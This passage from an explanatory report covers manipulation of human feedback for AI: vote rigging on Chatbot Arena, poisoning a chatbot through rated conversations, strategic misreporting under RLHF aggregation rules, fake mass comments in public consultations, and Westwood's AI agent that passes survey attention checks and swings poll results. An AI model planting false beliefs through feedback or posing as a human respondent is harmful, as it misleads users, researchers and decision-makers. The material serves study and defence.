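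The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, because it is a share of all users and OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Another petition, *Keep GPT‑4o as a Separate Legacy Model*, complained that ChatGPT was routing conversations to GPT-5 even when users had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI's count would depend on whether it recorded the model that users selected or the one that answered them.

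### How few votes move a leaderboard

Public leaderboards also collect people's judgements of chatbots, mainly to rank models rather than to train them. On Chatbot Arena, the most popular, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals which models wrote them only after the vote. Its operator, LMArena, reports in *Celebrating Community Impact* that visitors have cast more than 3 million votes on over 400 public models. The site has shown visitors tens of millions of pairs, so most comparisons end without a vote. A high rank is valuable publicity, and developers follow the results closely.

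Chatbot Arena rates models with the same kind of formula that reward models use. On its scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes, while one with a three-point lead wins only 50.4%. If the ratings of two models three points apart were based only on 10,000 votes between them, the leader would have about 5,043 votes and the other model 4,957. Another 87 votes for the second model would reverse their order.

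*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* used a simulation built on about 1.7 million past votes to estimate how many dishonest votes it would take to change the ranking on a real chatbot leaderboard. About a thousand were often enough to move a leading model up or down a place. Moving the fifth-ranked model to the top took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and the lowest-ranked model tested rose four places with 381.

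Because the site picks models at random, an attacker would have to go through many comparisons that did not include the target model. Moving the fifth-ranked model to the top would take about 206,000 comparisons. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a much more efficient strategy that could raise a model's position with only hundreds of comparisons. They too used a copy of past votes, so their experiments did not affect the public leaderboard.

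Both teams warned Chatbot Arena in 2024, before they published. The site already had bot detection, limits on how often each visitor could vote and checks for suspicious behaviour. It then began adding logins and CAPTCHAs, tests meant to block bots. If each account could take part in 50 comparisons a day, an attacker who needed 206,000 comparisons would have to run about 4,100 accounts to finish in a day, while one who needed 500 would have to run only 10.

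The site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from most people's, but a careful attacker can imitate ordinary voters. Publishing slightly inaccurate scores would make imitators easier to catch, but it would also make the leaderboard less useful. Requiring a login might change who votes and what they ask. None of these measures would stop somebody who could afford to hire many real people to vote.

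Chatbot Arena's ranking can be fragile even when everyone votes honestly. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang et al. (2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were notably more robust.

It is less clear whether anyone has rigged the real leaderboard. Chatbot Arena knew of no attempts when *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* appeared. But people can now make money from its rankings. The betting site Polymarket, for example, offered a market called *Best AI model on June 20* (2026) that paid out according to the leaderboard. One anonymous forum user claimed to have profited from such bets by rigging votes. The leaderboard's operators replied that their defences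 would defeat such an attack, but did not say whether those votes had counted.

Developers can also rise on a leaderboard without any false votes. A company might test ten equally good versions of a model before release and publish only the highest-scoring one. If chance typically shifts each score by ten points either way, the best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in, and that it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions.

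### One user's ratings in everyone's chatbot

Unlike leaderboard votes, which affect a model's rank, ratings used in training can affect its answers. Hillel and colleagues showed that a single user with no special access could change a model's answers for everyone, using only prompts and ratings. In their experiments, the user misreported by approving answers she knew contained false statements or unsafe code. After training on this feedback, the model repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote insecure programs.

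The researchers first measured how much harm such training could do if an attacker had direct access to the training data. Of the 2,000 examples they used, 200 were false and the rest came from a standard collection of ratings. The trained model chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a company that checked only general ability would probably have missed the problem. Ordinary users can't write training examples directly, but Hillel and colleagues found that they could still plant false information through hundreds of rated conversations.

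A large crowd of honest users protects against manipulation less here than in a star average. One of the invented facts was about a fictional animal called a "wag". Nobody else would have rated answers about wags, so the attacker supplied all the feedback. The simulated job applicants who put an unusual dash in their resumes had the same advantage. On a popular subject, other users' ratings would be more likely to contradict the attacker's.

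The experiments used small models, and the attacker supplied a tenth of the training examples. In a product with 10 million ratings, 200 false ones would make up 0.002%. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, but they did not test this on a commercial chatbot. A company may also filter its feedback or, like OpenAI, combine it with other reward signals.

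In 2016 users corrupted a public chatbot without using ratings. The chatbot was Microsoft's Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter. Treiman and colleagues recall that users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay's offensive posts were public, so people noticed them quickly. A false claim about an obscure subject could go unnoticed for much longer, because few users would ask about it and fewer would know the right answer.

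Hillel and colleagues recommend that companies audit user feedback before training on it. A simple check would flag claims that get most of their approval from a single account. An attacker could evade it by spreading the ratings over several accounts, and rejecting every claim with only one supporter would also discard corrections from the few users who know an obscure subject well.

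## Learning from human preferences when raters may misreport, 2023–2026

The audits that Hillel and colleagues recommend can catch some false feedback after people submit it. A company could instead try to train its chatbot in a way that gives raters no reason to lie. Under the usual method, a rater can sometimes move the reward model's scores in her favour by choosing the answer she thinks is worse.

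### How pooled comparisons work as votes

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the share of its comparisons with other answers that each answer wins. The model receives data on which answer won but not on who chose it or why, so it gives every comparison equal weight.

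One example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out. Suppose 80 students each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants, while another 20 each gain 20 points. Mentioning the grants would add 320 points overall, but 80% of comparisons would favour leaving them out.

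Those students are all honest, but a Borda count can also reward lying. Suppose five raters compare every pair of three answers, A, B and C. Three raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to C and C to A.

| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| One supporter of A falsely picks C over B | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Two supporters of A do so | 6 | 5 | 4 |

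If everyone is honest, B gets the highest score, about 0.3 points above A on the reward model's scale, even though three of the five raters prefer A. One false comparison produces a tie, and a second puts A ahead by about 0.3 points.

A's supporters can plan this only if they know that B is the main rival and that C is too weak to win, but an annotator who sees two answers to a prompt seldom knows what other answers the chatbot might give. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of seeing every pair, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models score answers that nobody has compared, so the effects of a false comparison are harder to predict.

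Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each answer, which shows where raters disagree. They tested this on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into unsafe answers, an ordinary reward model scored the unsafe answer higher 25% of the time. Judging each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. However, the method was designed for honest disagreement and could make lying more attractive, because a small group that always voted against an answer might pull down the bottom of its range.

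### How much damage one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models raters who care only about how the finished chatbot behaves. Each rater weights every feature of an answer, such as its accuracy or warmth, and values the answer at the weighted sum of its features. The more she values one answer over another, the more consistently she picks it. A strategic rater chooses as if she had different weights. The company wants the chatbot with the highest average value across raters.

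Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods of combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof. One of their examples uses two features, which could be accuracy and warmth. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so a company that maximizes the total value to both raters picks A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes accuracy, A's apparent total falls to 0.5, so the company picks B and she gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

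The second method is designed to make the worst-off rater as well off as possible. The same lie works there too, because it makes A appear to have no value to her.

A single rater can do far more damage than this. Suppose ten raters value A at 1 and B at 0, while an eleventh values A at 0 and B at 0.01. If she convinces the company that B is worth more than 10 to her, it will choose B, and the total value will fall from 10 to 0.01. In the paper's version, she misleads the company by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

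The proof allows one person's stated preference to be as strong as everyone else's combined, which a company could forbid. This particular lie would also fail if the company pooled all the raters' comparisons, as is usual. A rater who values A one point above B picks A about 73% of the time. If ten raters do that and the eleventh always picks B, A still wins 66% of the comparisons. The eleventh rater could change the result when a company estimates each person's preferences separately and then adds them up, as researchers have proposed doing to represent minorities more fairly.

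Preventing such lies completely can be just as harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible average value in the worst case. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99, for a total of 9.9. A method that is strategyproof for all possible preferences must follow one rater, choose between two answers fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Following one rater produces a total of only 1. The loss is much smaller when raters mostly agree, because any one of them would choose something the others like.

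### Taking the median of what people want

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the company can adjust each feature of the chatbot's behaviour independently. Their algorithm estimates every rater's weights from her comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it considers a range of plausible medians and picks the behaviour with the best worst-case result.

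If three raters give humour weights of −1, 0.5 and 2, the median is 0.5, so the chatbot becomes as funny as the company allows. As in the café example, the median would stay the same if the raters at −1 and 2 exaggerated their weights.

This would be exactly strategyproof if the company knew the weights that raters wanted to report. Since it has to estimate them, a rater may still gain a little by lying. The limit on her gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes, so making four times as many comparisons halves the limit. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the square root is 0.1, but at a minute per comparison, one person would need about 42 full-time weeks to make them.

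The algorithm's shortfall from the best possible average has a limit that grows with

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. If the company doubles the number of raters, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

The first term relies on the median weight approaching the mean as more raters join. That happens when preferences are spread symmetrically, but not when a minority cares much more than the majority. In the college example, the median student gives information about grants a weight of −1, while the mean is 3.2, so the algorithm would leave this information out however many students took part.

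The features of a chatbot's answers are also unlikely to be independent. More detail usually makes an answer longer, and a warmer answer may be less frank. When features are linked, a rater might misstate her view of one to get more of another, as the rater who pretended to dislike warmth did. Tournesol's capped median avoids this problem by scoring one video at a time.

### Judging a model by its effects

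In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe a model by its effects on people rather than its internal settings. They consider the questions a model will face, each with two possible answers. A model's "impact" is a list showing how much more or less of each feature people get than if the model chose its answers by tossing a coin. Multiplying each entry by the weight a person gives that feature, then adding the results, shows how much better or worse off the model makes her.

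Every strategyproof rule gives each person the impact she likes best from a menu of possible impacts. The menu depends only on what other people report, so she can't improve it by lying. This description doesn't show how to build such a rule, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that an explicit list of these rules remains an open problem.

They do identify one usable family of rules, called voting by issues. For each question, the result depends only on which answer each person prefers, not how strongly, and more support for an answer can never make it less likely. Examples include a majority vote on each question and a random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each question and follows her choice. The company doesn't need to hold a lottery, because a single model that varies its answers can have the same average effect, or come as close to it as the company likes.

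Ignoring how strongly people feel can harm them, as it would the low-income students. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can lose almost all possible benefit in the worst case. The loss was limited in their four datasets of real choices, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data would still have been better off with a coin toss than with the strategyproof model.

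Wojtowicz and colleagues also analyse how a company could guarantee everyone a minimum benefit. But this would presumably give people a reason to exaggerate how badly a model serves them, like the rater who made answer A look worthless to her.

### When ordinary training is already strategyproof

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary pooled training has the same average effect as picking a random rater for each question and copying her choice. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by lying.

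This result differs from the Borda example because the two assume different things about how the chatbot uses its scores. In the Borda example, the chatbot always gives the top-scoring answer, so A's supporters benefit from pushing B below A. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the chatbot chooses between the same pairs of answers as the raters did and picks the higher-scoring one more often, but not always. Each answer then appears as often as it won in the comparisons. In all three rows of the table, A has 6 of the 15 wins. A supporter of A who falsely picks C over B therefore gets C more often and B less often, with no gain for A. Actual training falls between these two assumptions, since it makes high-scoring answers more likely but doesn't make the chatbot always give the top-scoring one.

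A rater can gain by exaggerating if her choices would otherwise be inconsistent. Suppose she mildly prefers A to B and would normally pick it 60% of the time. If she supplies a tenth of the comparisons and picks A every time instead, the trained model will give A about 4 percentage points more often. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such exaggeration always benefits the rater in their mathematical model. This is an unusual kind of misreporting because she always picks the answer she prefers, and her choices mislead only a company that treats consistency as a measure of how strongly she prefers it.

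All of this assumes that the company knows roughly which questions people will ask, and that its list of features covers what they care about.

### Paying raters to agree

A company could also try to pay its annotators in a way that rewards honesty, but it can't check an opinion against the facts. Peer prediction schemes instead base payment on how each person's report compares with other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses two older versions alongside strategyproof RLHF. Output agreement pays people when their answers match. Bayesian truth serum also asks them to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

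Output agreement, like a bonus for matching the majority, gives annotators a reason to pick whatever they expect their colleagues to pick. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which this problem disappears. Each annotator ranks several answers, gaining a point for every pair that she and a colleague put in the same order and losing a point for every pair they order differently. If her colleague ranks three answers A, B, C, she scores 3 for the same ranking, 1 for A, C, B, and −3 for the reverse order.

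Chen and colleagues assume that the answers have a true order of quality, that each annotator sees it imperfectly, and that nobody expects any particular answer to be better before reading them. Under these assumptions, if answer A looks better than answer B to one annotator, another is more likely than not to agree. If the others rank honestly, an honest ranking gives her the highest expected pay. It also makes her at least as likely to reach any given score as a false ranking would, which matters if a company rehires only annotators above some threshold.

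These assumptions fit questions of quality (such as which summary is clearer) better than questions of value. If a low-income student prefers an answer that mentions grants but knows that 80% of her fellow annotators would rather not read about them, she can expect to lose 0.6 points by reporting her preference honestly and to gain 0.6 by picking the other answer.

In simulations with 25 annotators and 30 items, honest rankings earned more than random ones, as the theory predicts. Chen and colleagues also tried the scheme on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, where people's tastes differ. These generally earned more than random rankings, but not at every level of pay. Someone with unusual tastes might still earn more by copying the majority.

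Annotators can also earn the full reward by all submitting the same ranking without reading the answers. Suppose honest annotators agree on 70% of pairs, which earns them an average of 0.4 points per pair. If they all rank the answers in the order shown on screen, they earn a full point per pair. Chen and colleagues recommend shuffling and rewording the answers for each annotator, so that position cannot help them coordinate. They prove that no strategy then earns more than ranking honestly, provided annotators have nothing else to coordinate on. The only other strategy that earns as much is for everyone to reverse their honest ranking.

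Annotators could still coordinate on features that shuffling doesn't hide, such as which answer is longer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give the example of reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions.

The scheme also assumes that annotators care only about their pay. An annotator who wants to change the political slant of a chatbot's answers might give up a few cents per comparison to do it.

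### The raters that companies actually have

None of these proposals for strategyproof training or peer prediction includes a report of an AI laboratory using it. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model built with RLHF, it dealt with disagreement mainly through its choice of annotators. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Annotators hired this way have good reason to follow the researchers' instructions rather than push their own views. But this screening, like paying annotators to match an expert, reveals little about how people's opinions differ.

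Most research on annotators' incentives assumes the annotators are paid professionals, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out. Ordinary users are more likely than professionals to care how a chatbot treats them, but each has less influence. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, a user who supplies one in 10,000 of the comparisons on a question can change how often the chatbot gives a particular answer by at most 0.01 percentage points. One of 50 annotators doing equal shares of the work could change it by up to two points. The exception is a subject so obscure that one user supplies nearly all the ratings.

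The more sophisticated lies also require knowledge that few raters have. The rater who pretended to dislike warmth had to know which answers were possible, what the other rater wanted and how the company would combine their views. Always picking the answer that favours one's own side requires none of this knowledge, so it is probably the more realistic threat.

Many unreliable comparisons are not strategic. Some come from hasty annotators, and *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) predicts that they will choose at random if nobody checks their work. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without having a settled opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the study's data changed the majority's verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But removing inconsistent annotators also gives more influence to anyone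 who deliberately picks the same side every time.

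## Public consultations on AI and the problem of mass comments, 2017–2026

A government that consults the public usually has to accept comments from anyone, whereas an AI company can choose its annotators. US federal agencies publish a proposed rule and invite comments before making a final decision. Organisations with a stake in that decision have a reason to make their side look more popular than it is.

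### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

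Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments in favour of repealing net neutrality rules, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments supporting the rules. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million fake comments on that side, many of which gave addresses outside the United States. The fake comments were split almost evenly, with 8.5 million for repeal and 9.3 million against, and outnumbered genuine comments by about four to one.

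The investigators traced a chain of contractors. Broadband for America had hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired a small advertising firm. That firm said its advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to sign comments. In fact, it had copied about 1.4 million names from hacked records posted online in 2016, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"*. It took most of the rest from its own work on an earlier FCC consultation.

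The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs. Three other contractors, together responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay more than $4.4 million and change their methods.

### Weighing arguments and counting heads

The FCC's repeal of the rules doesn't show that the fake comments persuaded it. Marcum and Paine, two former federal officials who had to read and answer public comments, write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Agencies look for distinct arguments, and a million copies of one letter contain only one. Sending the same argument from extra accounts therefore gains nothing, which is what designers of false-name-proof voting rules wanted. But this approach also ignores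 how many people sincerely hold a view.

Marcum and Paine accept that a high number of comments can serve as a "social barometer" and draw press attention to a proposal. Campaign organisers evidently think it does more, since internal documents showed that the broadband campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

Officials who want to count responses have to remove the fake ones first. In October 2023 Britain's health department consulted the public on its plans for a smokefree generation, which included restrictions on disposable vapes. Bots produced 76% of the responses, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that puts the total at 118,756 responses.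 Almost all the bot responses opposed the restrictions on vapes, while 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. If every bot response opposed them, counting all the responses would have shown about 19% in favour.

These bots mostly targeted multiple-choice questions, which a simple script can answer, although the newspaper called them AI. Almost all of them also gave social media as the place they had heard of the consultation, an answer a more careful campaign would have varied.

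### Comment campaigns that use AI

In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air pollution agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that sells what it calls AI-powered advocacy tools. Agenda items usually attract no more than a handful of comments. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

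The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if it penalised gas appliances, and the consultant behind the email campaign said almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting, and many were worried about costs.

It is also unclear how many of the emails were false. The agency's cybersecurity staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their messages, and three knew nothing about the ones sent in their names. These replies show that something went wrong, but there are far too few to estimate how often. CiviClick's chief executive said the company had contacted more than half a million people, so all 20,000 messages could be genuine if 4% of those people responded.

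Similar accusations have followed CiviClick to North Carolina, where local officials said constituents had denied sending messages about gas infrastructure, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026). Environmental and health groups have pressed Californian officials to investigate the vote there, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

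Another case, from August 2026, concerns a federal proposal on 401(k) retirement accounts. Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 supportive comments and found some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). This is good evidence of impersonation, but not necessarily of AI use, since the net neutrality campaign involved impersonation without AI.

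The Los Angeles Times could not establish how the California campaign had used AI. CiviClick advertises software that helps write custom letters instead of identical ones. Custom letters would remove one sign of a coordinated campaign, since researchers found the Indian hashtag campaigns partly by looking for repeated text. They could also cause more trouble for an agency that weighs arguments than for one that counts comments. Staff can set aside 20,000 copies of a form letter after reading one, but they would have to read 20,000 different letters to learn that they all make the same point.

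### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic avoided mass comments by inviting the participants itself. In 2023 it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model evaluates possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and is then trained on those evaluations.

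For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense.

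Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the statements to 275 by removing those that were repetitive, offensive, unintelligible or irrelevant. They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

To choose among the rest, the software sorted participants into groups that had voted alike, and found two. It then multiplied together the share of each group that agreed with a statement:

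score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 650 members and group B has 350. A statement supported by 90% of A and 85% of B scores 0.77, while one supported by all of A and 60% of B scores 0.60, although their overall support is nearly the same (88% and 86%). This scoring method is a form of bridging, like the one Community Notes uses.

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was about 0.72, so at least 72% of each group must have agreed with every statement chosen. They also merged similar statements so that an idea would not gain weight just because many people had submitted it.

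*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. That seems too strong for the two groups the software identified, since either could block a statement the other liked. But the criticism is fair for any minority too small or scattered to form its own group.

The formula would not have protected an open version of the exercise from an organised bloc. If its votes had been distinctive enough for the software to treat it as a third group, the bloc could have reduced any statement's score almost to zero by voting against that statement. Invitation-only participation kept such groups out.

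Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

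These differences are modest, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. The experiment did show that public votes could change a trained model, but that model was experimental. Anthropic was using its own constitution for its commercial Claude models at the time.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked participants to judge examples but wrote the principles itself. Its Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) later gave a fuller account of the method.

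OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, which OpenAI had chosen in advance. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking.

A separate AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with those of participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec is open to interpretation and that a different AI model might have ranked the answers differently.

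OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In the first, an AI model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and tested whether the wording brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and an AI model checked them against the participants' explanations. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as how participants wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

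The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Participants did not vote on the final wording. OpenAI described changes to the text of the Spec but did not report how much those changes altered its models' answers.

Recruitment kept organised groups from joining in large numbers, and internal review prevented any group that did get in from forcing a change. The #Keep4o protesters could put public pressure on OpenAI, but they could not enrol themselves in this exercise. The review also allowed OpenAI to reject something that most participants sincerely wanted. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback mechanisms like this one, so the balance between public input and company judgement would have to be settled in each round.

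### What random selection keeps out

A campaign with 100,000 American supporters could send 100,000 comments to an open consultation. If the organisers instead drew 1,000 names at random from about 260 million American adults, they would pick 0.4 of the campaign's supporters on average, and most likely none. Requiring personhood credentials would not block the campaign's comments, because all 100,000 supporters are real people.

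Neither company drew a sample of this kind. A survey panel consists of people who signed up to answer questions, and matching them to the population by age and income doesn't make their opinions typical. A group that planned ahead could also join a panel before a consultation began. Writing to people at randomly chosen addresses would make this much harder, though many would not reply, and those who did might be unusually interested in AI.

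A citizens' assembly also starts with a lottery, but its members meet to hear evidence and discuss it before they decide. Meeting in person keeps out bots, and members who have to defend their views may find it harder to exaggerate them. But each member of an assembly of 100 has ten times the weight of a participant in a survey of 1,000, and lobbyists may learn who the members are.

Sampling does not encourage people to answer sincerely. It may give them more reason to exaggerate, because one person in 1,000 has far more influence than one commenter among 22 million. If votes in Anthropic's exercise had been spread evenly, each of the 275 statements would have received about 139. In a group that cast 50 of those, a single vote would change the group's approval by two percentage points. That could decide whether a statement near the cut-off passed, although voters would have had trouble knowing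 which statements were close to it.

### AI respondents in online surveys

Random selection also fails if the selected "person" is a program. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that takes online surveys. The agent starts with an invented age, income, education and home state, and remembers its earlier answers to stay consistent. It moves the mouse as a person would and makes occasional typing mistakes.

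The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. It also avoided most traps designed to reveal superhuman ability. When asked in a survey to recite the US Constitution or write FORTRAN code, it said it couldn't.

Westwood then told the agent to favour one party but still report its assigned party affiliation accurately. Support for a Republican presidential candidate in 2028 rose from 38% to 97% with a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1% with a pro-Democratic one. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, 10 to 52 such respondents would have been enough to change which candidate led. So few would have been enough because the race was close. A one-point lead in a poll of 1,600 people is 16 people, so 17 false respondents would reverse it.

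The experiment showed that an agent could complete a survey, but not that agents were doing so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that giving an agent a link to a survey is much easier than keeping a false account active on a platform that checks identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also object that Westwood did not release the agent's code. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

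Prolific also funded a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from old-fashioned scripts rather than capable AI agents. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood said outsiders could not verify the results because Prolific had not given them access to its detection tool.

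In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) provide a better estimate because they also tested 211 people in person. Their five most effective tests checked for signs of AI agents, such as unnatural typing or following instructions that only software could read. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk. Some of the online failures may have come from people who pasted in text or looked up answers.

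The tests caught every agent whose designer did not know what the tests were. They never caught an agent whose designer knew all of them, but that agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way. However, the cost is less likely to deter someone who wants to change the result than someone who takes surveys for the pay. Using 52 false respondents would cost about $324, although the attacker would also need to know the tests and get 52 accounts into the sample.

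*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a foot care survey whose organisers shared an open link on social media and through professional groups in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

People can cause similar problems without autonomous agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an international trade in survey fraud, in which people share methods for getting into surveys and sell each other worker accounts. Genuine participants may also let a chatbot answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on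 a page with an open-ended question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. If participants in a consultation about chatbots let a chatbot answer for them, the developer would partly be collecting the opinions of existing chatbots.
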